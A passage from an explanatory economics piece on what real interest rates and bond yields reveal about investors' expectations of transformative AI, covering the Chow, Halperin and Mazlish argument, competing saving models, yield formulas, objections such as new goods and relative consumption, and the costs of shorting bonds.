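In both Maresca's second paper and Chen's, people fear losing out to AI, but shareholders want a very high return in Maresca's and accept a low return on AI shares in Chen's. The difference comes from who holds the shares. Investors who would lose from AI pay extra for AI shares because they treat them as insurance. Investors who already stand to gain from AI pay less because the shares would add to a bet they have already made.

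### Which assumptions reverse the result

The table compares the models with the standard case, in which growth arrives whether or not anyone invests.

| Model | Who saves, and why | Safe interest rate | Investment in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative household | Everyone, but less than before because they expect to be rich | Rises | Falls, unless AI makes it more productive |
| Maresca (2025) | Everyone, to win a share of AI labour | Rises from 3% to 10–16% | Total investment soars, with no separate figure for compute |
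| Caballero | Capitalists, who want wealth for its own sake | Rises in the boom, then settles slightly lower | Rises, and the capital remains if the boom lasts long enough |
| Maresca (2026) | Workers without access to shares, who fear for their wages | Falls to near zero | Unclear, because shareholders demand over 20% |
| Chen | Investors who fear that AI will cut their consumption | Falls (implied) | Not modelled, but AI companies can sell shares at high prices |

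In both of Maresca's papers, people fear that AI will take their wages. The safe rate rises if they can buy productive capital, because they then have no use for bonds, and falls if they can buy only safe assets, because demand for those assets grows. The Breakdown reports that Maresca sees no contradiction, because the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". This fairly answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves a range from about 0% to 16%, with no indication of where the real economy lies within it.

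To narrow the range, we would need to know what people who expect to lose from AI do with an extra dollar of savings. Knowing whether they can buy shares isn't enough, because a worker who could buy an index fund but keeps everything in a bank account affects the safe rate in much the same way as one who can't. Surveys that cover each person's job, expectations of AI and investments would help more than figures on total share ownership.

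The equity premium depends partly on who owns AI companies. If founders and early investors hold the largest stakes, as Chen assumes, a typical pension saver could own some AI shares and still lose overall when AI takes over their job. That saver would want more AI shares as insurance. But if the people who trade most of the listed shares are already heavily invested in AI, they would demand a higher return to buy more.

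Caballero's assumption about saving is better supported. The paper draws on research by Straub (2019), which found that richer households spend less of each additional dollar, and by Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020) on what they call the saving glut of the rich. Suppose workers save 5 cents of an extra dollar and owners save 40 cents. Moving a tenth of national income from wages to profits would then raise saving by 3.5% of national income. That would noticeably increase the supply of funds, although AI investment on the scale that GATE recommends would require several times as much.

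It is less clear that people would save a larger share if AI made everyone rich. Some of the rich may save to stay ahead of others, and a boom that raised everyone's wealth equally would give them no new reason to save. In Caballero's model, only absolute wealth matters, so the interest rate keeps falling as capitalists get richer.

Falling bond yields can't show which model is right, because several of them predict lower rates. Caballero interprets the small falls in long-term yields around AI model releases as a sign that capitalists will become richer. Maryam Farboodi, who helped document those falls, suggested in an interview with MIT Sloan that investors might instead be worried about lost jobs and inequality.

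The models differ more clearly on the return on shares. In Maresca's race, owners accept a return on productive capital below the bond rate, whereas in the model with excluded workers they demand a return more than 20 percentage points above it. A growth modeller who splits the household into workers and owners should therefore report the expected return on shares next to the safe rate. It is also worth running the model both with workers free to buy shares and with workers limited to bonds. According to Maresca's 2026 abstract, yields fall only slightly at every maturity before AI arrives, even if AI spreads quickly. Investors could therefore firmly expect transformative AI with almost no effect on bond yields.

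## Working out what a bond yield says about AI timing

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish base their argument on the standard case, in which AI either makes most people much richer or kills everyone. The argument requires only the real yield on a long-term government bond and a theory of why people save, with no knowledge of chips or algorithms.

### The argument of January 2023

A high chance of transformative AI should raise long-term real yields, because people who expect to be much richer or dead have little reason to save. This holds whether or not the AI is *aligned*, meaning that its goals match human values.

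But long-term real yields were low. According to *AGI and the EMH*, the post that made the argument, the 10-year and 30-year American yields both ended 2022 at 1.6%. The 30-year yield had been below zero as recently as March 2022, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or were badly wrong.

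The "EMH" in the title stands for the *efficient market hypothesis*, which says that prices already reflect all public information. The post treats this as a reasonable starting assumption and gives examples of market prices revealing surprising information. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while shares in producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from these prices that the bomb used lithium.

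Anyone who thought the market was wrong could bet on real yields rising, or borrow at low rates and spend the money before AI arrived. To estimate how much money was at stake, the post uses the rule that the percentage fall in a bond's price is roughly its *duration* (the average wait for its payments, in years) times the rise in yields. Privately held Treasuries were worth $17 trillion and had an average duration of about 4 years, so a three-point rise would cost their owners about $2 trillion, or about $1 trillion counting only bonds with more than ten years to run. Long-term real yields have since risen by more than a point, so the bet on rising yields has done well, but it would have paid off whatever caused the rise.

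Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares as a measure of expectations about AI because growth and extinction would push share prices in opposite directions. Growth may raise profits, but extinction would make shares worthless. Transformative AI might also come from a company that isn't listed, or a government might seize the profits. Even good news about growth can lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. If θ is above 1, the higher interest rate lowers share prices by more than the extra profits raise them.

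### How the argument changed between versions

The post claimed that transformative AI would raise real rates under every mainstream economic model. The November 2023 paper, marked as preliminary, is more cautious. It drops the trading advice and the claim in the post's title that markets were not expecting AI within 30 years, and concludes that watching real rates is a promising way to forecast AI. It also adds survey evidence and works through several kinds of economic model.

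By December 2024 the paper's title had become *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. The abstract no longer mentioned other asset prices, and it emphasized more the finding that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates.

The June 2026 version keeps the link from growth and extinction to interest rates, according to Andrews and Farboodi, who cite it. It also allows that uncertainty about AI could lower rates by leading people to save more as a precaution. Its appendix lists models in which faster growth could leave real yields flat or lower them. This can happen if people judge their consumption against their neighbours', if they don't look ahead, or if new products keep extra spending valuable. The point about new products was added after the original post, according to a comment on *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a forum post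 that criticised the argument.

These exceptions mostly concern growth. Extinction risk would still raise yields in those models, because neither envy of the neighbours nor new products would make saving worthwhile for people who do not expect to live to use their savings.

### Real rates and later growth

The simplest evidence in the post is a set of scatterplots comparing the yield on inflation-linked bonds at the end of each year with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. The data start in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. Higher yields went with higher later growth. In a straight line fitted to the 10-year data, each extra percentage point of yield goes with about one extra point of annual growth. The line forecasts growth of 2.6% a year from the American yield of 1.6%, and 0.7% from a British yield of −0.2%.

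These charts contain much less information than the number of dots suggests, because successive ten-year periods share nine of their years and the four countries contain only about ten separate decades between them. Yields and growth also both drifted down over the period, which would produce a positive link even if neither affected the other. The authors acknowledge the overlap and that the link doesn't prove causation. As a check, they compared ordinary bond yields with later growth in money terms for 39 countries, with data going back to 1954, and again found a positive link. They consider this weaker evidence because differences in inflation could account for much of it.

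The 2023 paper tests the link more directly by using what forecasters expected at the time. Chow and colleagues use surveys covering 89 countries, in which the company Consensus Economics asks professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years. Where a country has no inflation-linked bonds, they subtract expected inflation from its ordinary bond yield. They also subtract an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against the government failing to pay.

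In all twelve of their comparisons, over periods ranging from the gap between two surveys to five years, real rates rise when expected growth rises. A one-point rise in expected growth goes with a rise in real rates of between 0.2 and 1 point, and 0.53 on average. Changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the variation in real rates.

If there were no other influences, the 0.53 would be an estimate of θ, well below the 1 to 3 that most studies of asset owners suggest. Errors in measuring expected growth would push the estimate down, which could explain some of the difference. Halperin gave a higher figure, "something around one", in a 2026 interview that the economist Scott Sumner quotes. A jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by 28 percentage points with a slope of 1, but by only 15 with a slope of 0.53.

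Using either number means extrapolating far beyond the data. To limit noise, the paper excludes cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, whereas transformative AI would change it by 28 points. The causal evidence was also incomplete as of November 2023. Chow and colleagues planned to use news about patents to isolate changes in growth expectations unrelated to interest rates, but they had not finished that section.

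### Extinction and saving

No data can show directly how bond yields respond to a risk of human extinction. The nearest evidence comes from people who learn something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment became available near them. Also in Malawi, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

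All of this fits the theory, but it is evidence about individuals. Someone who expects to die early can spend their savings while everyone else keeps producing and lending. If everyone expects to die early, the interest rate has to adjust, and nobody has observed that.

### The rates that Cotra's timelines imply

The historical data can't be used to model extinction or an outcome that investors give a 20% chance, so *AGI and the EMH* uses the Euler equation with θ = 1 and ρ = 1%. In the model, the economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that everyone dies. The yearly chance of arrival follows Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast: 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, for a cumulative chance of about 63% over thirty years.

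The model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities. The actual yield was 1.6%, so the model's rate is too high even without AI. The paper therefore focuses on the difference of about three points between its two rates.

The Euler equation gives a real rate of 31% when everyone is certain of 30% growth. If AI might not arrive, people still want savings for the futures without it, and that demand keeps the bond's price up and its yield down. This is why the effect can be as small as three percentage points.

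For the same reason, the model's rate depends little on whether AI kills people or makes them rich. Raising the chance of extinction on arrival from zero to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Adding a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053 reduces the effect of AI from about three percentage points to two. The arrival date matters far more. The table shows how much different beliefs add to the 30-year real yield in the post's model, and what the yield without AI would have to be for the total to match the actual yield.

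| Belief about transformative AI | Added to the 30-year yield | No-AI rate needed, end of 2022 (yield 1.6%) | No-AI rate needed, late 2026 (yield about 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% within 5 years, same yearly chance afterwards | 13.0 points | −11.4% | −10.0% |
| 50% within 10 years, same yearly chance afterwards | 6.5 points | −4.9% | −3.5% |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast | 3.1 points | −1.5% | −0.1% |
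| 20% within about 20 years | 1.1 points | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 10% within about 20 years | 0.5 points | 1.1% | 2.5% |

(The last column applies the same chances counting from 2026 instead of 2023.)

Nobody thinks the 30-year real rate would be −10% without AI, so investors did not hold the first belief at either date. It is nearly as hard to argue that they held the second. But a rate of 1.1% or 2.5% without AI would surprise nobody, so they may well have held the last belief at both dates. Cotra's forecast looked implausible as a description of what investors believed at the end of 2022, and it still looks unlikely in late 2026, though less so.

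### An upper limit on the effect of AI

A simpler formula gives nearly the same answers without a model of growth. Without any prospect of transformative AI, a bond that makes a single payment of $1 in T years would have a price of e^(−r₀T), where r₀ is its continuously compounded yield.

Now suppose there is a probability p that transformative AI arrives before the bond matures and makes the $1 worthless to its holder, because the holder is either dead or has everything they could want. The bond is then worth something only in the remaining 1 − p of cases, so its price falls to (1 − p) × e^(−r₀T). The yield that matches this price is

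r = r₀ − ln(1 − p) / T

The last term is the amount AI adds to the yield. A 50% chance of arrival adds 6.9 percentage points on a 10-year bond but only 2.3 on a 30-year bond, because the same loss is spread over more years. A 20% chance adds 2.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

These figures are upper limits because they assume the $1 payment is worth nothing to the bondholder after AI arrives. If it is worth m times its usual value, the addition to the yield is −ln(1 − p(1 − m)) / T. If AI makes the bondholder poorer, the $1 is worth more than usual, so m is above 1 and the yield falls.

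Andrews and Farboodi derive a formula with the same structure from a model in which bond payments stop mattering after an unknown date. With Cotra's probabilities and certain extinction, the formula gives 6.3% a year after conversion to yearly compounding, the same as the post's model.

Turned round, the formula gives a probability:

p = 1 − e^(−(r − r₀)T)

This is the *smallest* probability that could explain the gap between the actual yield and the no-AI rate, assuming that AI explains all of it. It is easily mistaken for the largest. If the bond's payments keep half their value after AI arrives, the probability investors assign is twice as high. A forecaster who treats the figure as an upper limit must also assume that AI will make the payments nearly worthless, as extinction or many years of 30% growth would.

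### Choosing the bond

The bond has to mature after the date the forecaster is interested in, and preferably well after it. Extinction makes a payment worthless at once, but faster growth reduces a payment's value more the later it is due. With θ = 1, if growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%, a payment due one year after the jump keeps 78% of its value, one due after five years keeps 29%, and one due after ten years keeps 9%.

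A low 10-year bond yield is surprisingly weak evidence against a growth boom within ten years. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that 30% growth starts in the next ten years, with the same yearly chance afterwards. The 10-year yield rises by only about 4 percentage points, because AI that arrives in year nine has barely made anyone richer by year ten. The 30-year yield rises by 6.5 percentage points in the post's model, partly because the cumulative chance of AI keeps rising after year ten.

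The 10-year yield is more sensitive than the 30-year yield to a one-off risk in the next few years. Suppose investors saw a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and none later. The 10-year yield would rise by 6.9 points and the 30-year yield by 2.3, leaving the 10-year yield more than four points higher. In late 2026 the two were roughly equal. This comparison requires only the usual difference between the two yields, not the level of the no-AI rate. However, it can't detect a constant yearly risk, because that raises both yields equally.

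Andrews and Farboodi show that comparing two assets that pay out on the same date doesn't help. Extinction would make both payments worthless, so the risk of it lowers both prices by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged.

The formula also assumes a bond with a single payment, but the U.S. Treasury publishes par yields, the yields on bonds that pay interest along the way. If the yearly chance of AI is constant, the difference is small. If most of the risk comes early, par yields rise by more than the formula gives, because AI would wipe out the interest payments too. For example, with a no-AI rate of 2% and a 50% chance of extinction in the first year and none later, the yield on a single-payment 30-year bond rises by 2.3 percentage points, while the par yield rises by about 4.5. Low par yields are therefore even stronger evidence against an imminent disaster than the formula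 suggests.

### Allowing for premiums

The yield on an inflation-protected Treasury bond includes more than a pure interest rate. It includes a *term premium*, which pays investors for the risk that real rates will change while they hold the bond. It may also include a *liquidity premium*, because these bonds are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasuries. Both usually push the yield up. The government's guarantee to repay at least the original principal, even if prices have fallen, pushes it down slightly.

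Economists estimate these premiums with statistical models of how yields at different maturities move together. Christensen and Rudebusch compare four such models. Two use only TIPS prices, and the other two also use ordinary Treasuries. All four remove the term premium, but only two also correct for liquidity. Each model produces an estimate of the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, and the highest and lowest estimates typically differ by about a percentage point.

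The actual yield and the no-AI rate should either both include the usual premiums or both exclude them. If the no-AI rate is an average of past TIPS yields, it already includes the premiums, so they cancel. If it comes from the Euler equation, it excludes them, so the forecaster has to remove them from the actual yield. Including them in only one of the two rates could easily create a false signal of a percentage point or more.

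### Choosing the rate without transformative AI

The no-AI rate is the hardest number to choose, because nobody can observe it. Under the post's assumptions, the Euler equation gives 2.8%. The historical average of the 10-year real yield is much lower, at 0.99% over the life of the series, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026), but that series covers a period when real yields were unusually low.

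The four statistical models estimate the rate that investors expect, which already includes whatever chance investors give to AI. These estimates therefore can't settle what a bond yield implies about AI timing.

Using the yield from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 has a different weakness, because it treats every change since then as news about AI. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (31 March 2026), Halperin instead attributes the rise in yields since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

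A reasonable range for the no-AI rate therefore runs from about 1% to 2.8%, and some people would make it wider.

### Applying the formula to actual yields

The table shows American real yields since 2022.

| Date | 10-year | 30-year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 (low point) | below −1% | below 0% | *AGI and the EMH* |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% | *AGI and the EMH* |
| January 2023 (average) | 1.29% | | St. Louis Fed |
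| July 2025 | 2.06% | | YCharts |
| 31 March 2026 | | 2.75% | Mercatus Center |
| 13 July 2026 | 2.36% | | YCharts |
| October 2026 (average) | 2.78% | | St. Louis Fed |
| 16 November 2026 | 2.92% | about 3% | EconoTimes; 30-year figure estimated |

The last 30-year figure is a rough estimate. The ordinary 30-year yield was 5.27% on 21 August 2026, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). In November, the gap between ordinary and real 10-year yields was 2.2 points. If the gap is similar for 30-year bonds, their real yield is about 3%.

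The next table gives the smallest probability of transformative AI that would explain these yields at different no-AI rates, assuming that AI accounts for the whole gap and that its yearly chance is roughly constant.

| No-AI rate | By 2032, from the 10-year yield at the end of 2022 | By 2052, from the 30-year yield at the end of 2022 | By 2036, from the 10-year yield in November 2026 | By 2056, from the 30-year yield in late 2026 |
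|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 38% | 25% | 59% |
| 1% | 6% | 16% | 17% | 45% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the end of 2022, bond yields implied no chance of transformative AI if the no-AI rate was 2% or more, and only a 16% chance in thirty years if it was 1%. The January 2023 reading of the market was therefore reasonable, provided the no-AI rate was not close to zero. Using the January average of 1.29% for the 10-year yield would lower the figure for 2032 from 6% to 3%.

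The 2026 yields are much harder to interpret. A 30-year yield of 3% implies at least a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2056 if the no-AI rate is 1%, but about 6% if it is the post's own 2.8%. Someone can therefore argue either that investors now expect transformative AI or that they don't by choosing a different no-AI rate, and we can't determine from bond yields which rate is correct.

An error of one percentage point in the no-AI rate can make a 10-year bond appear to imply a 10% probability of AI arriving, and a 30-year bond a 26% probability, when their yields reflect no such chance. The longer bond covers more years in which AI might arrive, but the error also accumulates over more years. An error of this size is realistic, since the four statistical models disagree by about one point on a closely related number.

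### Comparing yields with a forecast of AI capabilities

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If bond payments became worthless at that point, this risk would add 4.3 to 10.5 percentage points to the 10-year yield and 1.4 to 3.5 points to the 30-year yield. The no-AI rate would then have to be between −1.4% and −7.6% to match the 10-year yield in November 2026.

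But bond yields depend on how much people will be able to consume, which could rise later than the AI capabilities in the forecast. Even once AI could do every job, firms would need time to build robots and power plants, and regulators might slow them down. The rise in consumption would be delayed further if early gains in output went mostly into more chips and factories, as they do in GATE.

Suppose investors see a 50% chance that consumption growth will jump from 1.8% a year to a higher rate five years from now and stay there. The table shows how much this adds to the yield on single-payment bonds when θ = 1.

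| Growth after the jump | Added to the 10-year yield | Added to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 30% | 4.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Payment worthless | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

An investor could agree with the AI Futures Project about AI capabilities but expect growth of only 5% a year, and pay nearly the same price for a 10-year bond as an investor who ignored AI. Growth of 5% would be extraordinary for the United States, but its effect on the yield, a percentage point or less, is too small to separate from errors in estimating what the yield would be without AI.

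The 30-year yield is also bad at distinguishing between large effects. It rises almost as much for 10% growth as for 30%, because once growth is fast enough to make the payment nearly worthless, faster growth hardly changes the price. In this example the 10-year yield distinguishes between the two growth rates much better.

Halperin takes a similar view. In the March 2026 interview, he noted that the 30-year real rate of 2.75% was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought that rate ruled out a widespread, confident expectation of 30% growth in the near future, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates.

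## Checking the assumptions behind a forecast from bond yields

Even with the right no-AI rate, a forecast from bond yields rests on the assumptions that an extra dollar will be worth less to people once transformative AI arrives, and that those who expect this save less today. Investors must also have thought about the question and be able to trade on their answer in amounts large enough to move the yield. Critics have disputed each of these assumptions.

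We can compare the objections by how much each would change a single forecast. In the example at the end of the previous section, investors see a 50% chance that consumption growth will jump from 1.8% to 30% a year in five years' time. With θ = 1, this adds 4.4 percentage points to the 10-year yield and 2.3 points to the 30-year yield.

### New goods that keep extra money valuable

The Euler equation assumes that growth gives people more of the same goods, so those who already have plenty gain little from having more. But growth also brings goods that nobody could buy before. Decker, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, gives the example of television sets, which have become better as well as cheaper. If AI mostly improves what a dollar can buy, people may want to save more for the future, and artificial general intelligence could arrive while interest rates are falling and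 saving is high.

Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a version of the Golden Horde, a medieval Mongol kingdom, in which horses are the only consumer good. People soon have all the horses they want, and no number of horses would make them as well off as a middle-class American today. But if they knew that smartphones and modern medicine were coming, they would have good reason to save.

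The idea predates the debate about AI. In *New goods and asset prices*, Scanlon (2019) added new kinds of products to a standard model of asset prices and found that they encourage saving and lower the risk-free rate.

Trammell's version changes the formula for the interest rate to

r = ρ + θ × (g − v)

where v is the growth rate of the range of products. If people consume twice as much but spread it over twice as many products, they have no more of each product than before, and an extra dollar is worth as much as ever. Only products that do something new count towards v. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't, because people could already buy two loaves.

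Suppose the real rate is 3%, ρ is 1% and consumption grows by 2% a year. The ordinary formula then gives a θ of 1. But if the range of products has been growing by 1% a year, consumption of each product has grown by only 1% a year, so θ must be 2. A forecaster who chooses θ to match today's interest rate has therefore already allowed for new goods arriving at their usual pace.

If AI raises consumption growth to 30%, the interest rate depends on how fast the product range grows. If the range keeps growing by 1%, the rate is 59%. If it still grows half as fast as consumption, at 15%, the rate is 31%, which is what the ordinary formula gives with θ = 1. The rate is 11% if the range grows by 25%, and it is back to 3% if the range grows by 29%. If the range grows faster than that, AI lowers the rate. New goods therefore reverse the forecast only if AI speeds up the invention of new kinds of products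 much more than it speeds up consumption.

The table shows how the yields in the main example change if new goods cancel part of the extra fall in the value of a dollar.

| Share of the extra fall that new goods cancel | Added to the 10-year yield | Added to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 90% | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
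| 110% | −0.6 points | −1.2 points |

The 30-year yield hardly changes when new goods cancel half of the fall, because 25 years of such fast growth would still make the bond's payment nearly worthless. The prospect of 30% growth would show up in the 30-year yield unless new goods cancelled almost all of the fall.

In a September 2025 interview, Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin called this one of the two or three best objections but was not convinced by it. Halperin replied that faster growth has gone with higher real rates in the past, even though it brought new goods, and that people will be rich enough to buy the new goods without having saved for them.

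The second reply depends on what the new goods cost. Suppose AI raises a household's income from $60,000 to $600,000 a year. The household could then afford a life-extending treatment that costs $50,000 a year without saving today, but it would have a strong reason to save for one that costs $2 million.

The historical reply is also weaker than it looks. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) use American interest rates to work out how fast the value of an extra dollar of spending has fallen. They take ρ to be 1% and the average real rate from 1940 to 2024 to be 0.9%, which implies that the value of an extra inflation-adjusted dollar hardly changed. With θ = 1 and no new goods, consumption growth of 2% a year would have cut that value by about four-fifths.

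But the average includes the 1940s, when the real rate was −3.9%. Without that decade, the average is about 1.6%, and the value of a dollar falls by about 0.6% a year. The method also treats anything else that holds interest rates down, such as precautionary saving, as if it kept money valuable. The method restates Weil's risk-free rate puzzle, so it isn't independent evidence that new goods solve it.

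New goods would also help with the puzzle about shares. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper in which Trammell argues that people can save a lot even if the benefit of extra consumption today falls rapidly, because new products will make money more useful later. People could then be very cautious about risk without demanding a high interest rate.

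In the forum debate about this objection, one commenter argued that new goods have considerably slowed the fall in the value of money but not stopped it, and that most investors who expected an AI boom would expect the same again. This middle position seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. If it is right, low yields are still evidence against fast growth, but weaker evidence, especially at ten years.

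New goods also make "fast growth" harder to define. Trammell and Jones describe an economy that produces only food, with productivity rising by 5% a year, until someone invents the string quartet, where productivity rises by only 1%. People gradually spend more of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though everyone is better off than they would have been without music. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* gives an example in which a second good cuts the growth rate to 1/67 of what it would otherwise have been. Low yields may therefore be stronger evidence that investors don't expect 30% growth in measured GDP than that they don't expect a technological revolution.

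### Comparing yourself with the neighbours

People may care less about how much they consume than about how it compares with what others have. If only one person became three times richer, they might have little use for another dollar, as Trammell notes, but if their neighbours had also become three times richer, they might still want to keep up.

Chow and colleagues consider an extreme case in which people care only about how far their consumption is above or below the average, in dollars. If AI raises everyone's consumption by the same dollar amount, that gap stays the same, and so does the value of an extra dollar. The prospect of a boom would then have no effect on interest rates.

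That result requires people to envy others based on differences in dollars. If they compare themselves in percentages instead, an extra dollar is worth half as much once everyone is twice as rich, because it adds half as much to a person's percentage lead over others. The interest rate then rises by one percentage point for each extra point of growth, whatever θ is. This is the same increase as without envy when θ = 1, and half the increase without envy when θ = 2.

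Suppose people value only their consumption above 80% of the average. When everyone's consumption doubles, the amount above that level doubles too, so the value of an extra dollar falls just as fast as it would if people didn't compare themselves with others.

Habits work in a similar way, except that people compare their consumption with their own past consumption. Someone who expects to develop expensive tastes has more reason to save. Chow and colleagues report that faster growth still raises the real rate in such models.

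### Households that don't look ahead

If households are as slow to react to news as Crawley and Gamber found, and bond traders are equally short-sighted, yields won't move in advance.

Bond traders can look ahead even if households don't. Apart from the term premium, a 30-year yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the next 30 years. If traders are sure that the short-term real rate will be 2% for five years and then 10% for the next 25, the 30-year real yield should already be almost 9%, and the 10-year real yield 6%. Chow and colleagues mention a model with short-sighted consumers and forward-looking financial markets.

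This only requires short-term rates to rise once the boom is under way. They probably would, because even households that never plan ahead spend more when their pay goes up, and companies would compete for funds to build with. The forecast therefore depends less on whether households look ahead than on whether traders do.

### Whether people facing extinction would spend more

A reader of the January 2023 post argued that people should plan for a future in which humanity survives, because their savings will make no difference if it dies out and they will be glad of them if it survives. Card players reason the same way when they can win only if the next card is an ace, so they play as if it will be one.

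The analogy fails because a card player gets nothing from a losing hand, while people enjoy what they spend before a disaster whether or not it comes. The argument works for someone who cares only about the long run, but most people also care about the next few years.

A more practical worry is that households may not bother to change their plans. Suppose a household has $2 million to spend over fifty years, earns no interest and spends $40,000 a year. It then learns of a 50% chance that humanity will die out in five years' time. With θ = 1, its best plan is to spend about $73,000 a year for five years and, if it survives, $36,000 a year after that. But switching to this plan benefits the household only as much as a 3% rise in spending every year would. Many people would forgo a gain of that size to avoid redoing their finances, or because the warning might be wrong.

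Even if the benefit of following the plan is small, households with savings that followed it would spend over 80% more in the first five years. For saving to be as attractive as it was before the warning, each dollar saved would have to double over those five years, a return of about 15% a year. The effect on yields therefore depends on how many people act on a fairly weak incentive.

A person who expects to die young may still save for their children, but extinction risk weakens that reason to save because the children would die too. Evidence from people with a fatal illness should therefore, if anything, understate how much extinction risk discourages saving. Some people might use their savings to try to prevent extinction, but that also means spending the money today.

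Besides the studies on Malawi and Huntington's disease, Chow and colleagues cite an American survey in which people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after researchers controlled for income, attitudes to risk and cognitive ability. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, each extra year of life expectancy was associated with 3% more years of education. The Sri Lankan case is closer to a risk that a whole society shares, but education is only one kind of saving.

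Fear of nuclear war is the closest thing in the data to fear of extinction. Chow and colleagues report that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely saved more, which would contradict the theory, but that countries with more fear of war tended to save less, which fits it. The title of the 1993 survey study, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, suggests that the American result also supports the theory, so Chow and colleagues' summary is hard to interpret. The survey had only 431 respondents, and all of these results are correlations. Many people also expected to survive a nuclear war, so fear of one would be a poor guide to fear of extinction even if the results were clear.

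### What an informed investor gains by betting on higher yields

Even if most savers never think about AI, a few well-informed investors might be able to correct bond yields by betting that they will rise. Halperin and colleagues suggested this trade in January 2023.

Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, objects that the bet ties up investors' money until it is useless to them, because by the time they are proved right they are either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. If an asset paid $100 the day after transformative AI arrived, nobody would want to own it on the last day before the payout, so nobody would buy it the day before that to resell it, and so on back to the present.

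This is correct for an asset that pays only after AI arrives, but someone who bets against bonds can profit as soon as their price falls. To *short* a bond, an investor borrows it, sells it, and hopes to buy it back at a lower price before returning it. The price falls when other investors change their minds, which could happen years before AI has any other effect.

Suppose an investor shorts $100,000 of 30-year inflation-protected bonds that yield 3%, roughly the yield in late 2026. If the yield rises to 5% straight away, the bonds fall to $69,300 and the investor gains $30,700. (The duration rule gives $39,200, but it overstates the loss in value when yields rise this much.)

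Waiting is expensive because the investor has to pay the bond's 3% interest to its owner, plus a fee for borrowing it, and earns interest only on the cash from the sale. If that cash earns 1.5% after inflation and the fee is 0.5%, the position costs 2% a year, or $2,000. Small investors pay much higher fees. A reader of the January 2023 post who looked into shorting a fund of long-dated TIPS found fees of 4% to 6.4% a year. With a 5% fee, the position costs $6,500 a year.

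| When the yield rises from 3% to 5% | Gain from the fall in price | Profit if waiting costs 2% a year | Profit if waiting costs 6.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $30,300 | $28,300 | $23,800 |
| After 5 years | $28,200 | $18,200 | −$4,300 |
| After 10 years | $24,900 | $4,900 | −$40,100 |
| After 15 years | $20,800 | −$9,200 | −$76,700 |

(All amounts are after inflation and leave out interest on the running costs.)

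The large investor can be almost twelve years early, and the small one only a little over four. Halperin makes the same point about all bets that pay off slowly. Years before an American presidential election, prediction markets often give people who will never win far too high a chance of winning, because anyone who bets against them has to lock up money until the market corrects itself.

An investor can also run out of money before the forecast proves right. Suppose the lender of the bonds demands $20,000 as security. If the yield falls from 3% to 2% before it rises, the bonds gain $22,400 in value. That loss to the investor exceeds the security and may force them to close the position. The 30-year real yield rose by more than one and a half percentage points in 2022, so a one-point fall is quite possible. Keeping more cash in reserve makes the bet safer but reduces its return.

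Jakob is right that the bet depends on other people noticing in time. Suppose an investor is certain that AI will arrive in eight years and thinks other investors will notice either after five years or not at all. At a cost of 2% a year, the investor earns $18,200 in the first case and loses $16,000 in the second, so the bet needs at least a 47% chance that others will notice to break even. That is demanding, but an investor who expects AI to become steadily more impressive before it becomes transformative could easily think the chance is that high.

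Bets that other people will change their minds about AI have already made money in the stock market. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Halperin describes a hedge fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer who expects powerful AI soon. The fund had reportedly grown to about $1.5 billion and earned a return of 47%. Aschenbrenner also expects real rates to rise eventually, as bond traders take AI more seriously.

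This success may help to keep bond yields low. A commenter on Jakob's post who knew many investors with similar beliefs said these investors preferred AI shares because the returns were better. They also liked cheap 30-year mortgages, which are a mild bet on higher rates that small investors can make without paying a fee to borrow bonds.

### How much money it takes to move the yield

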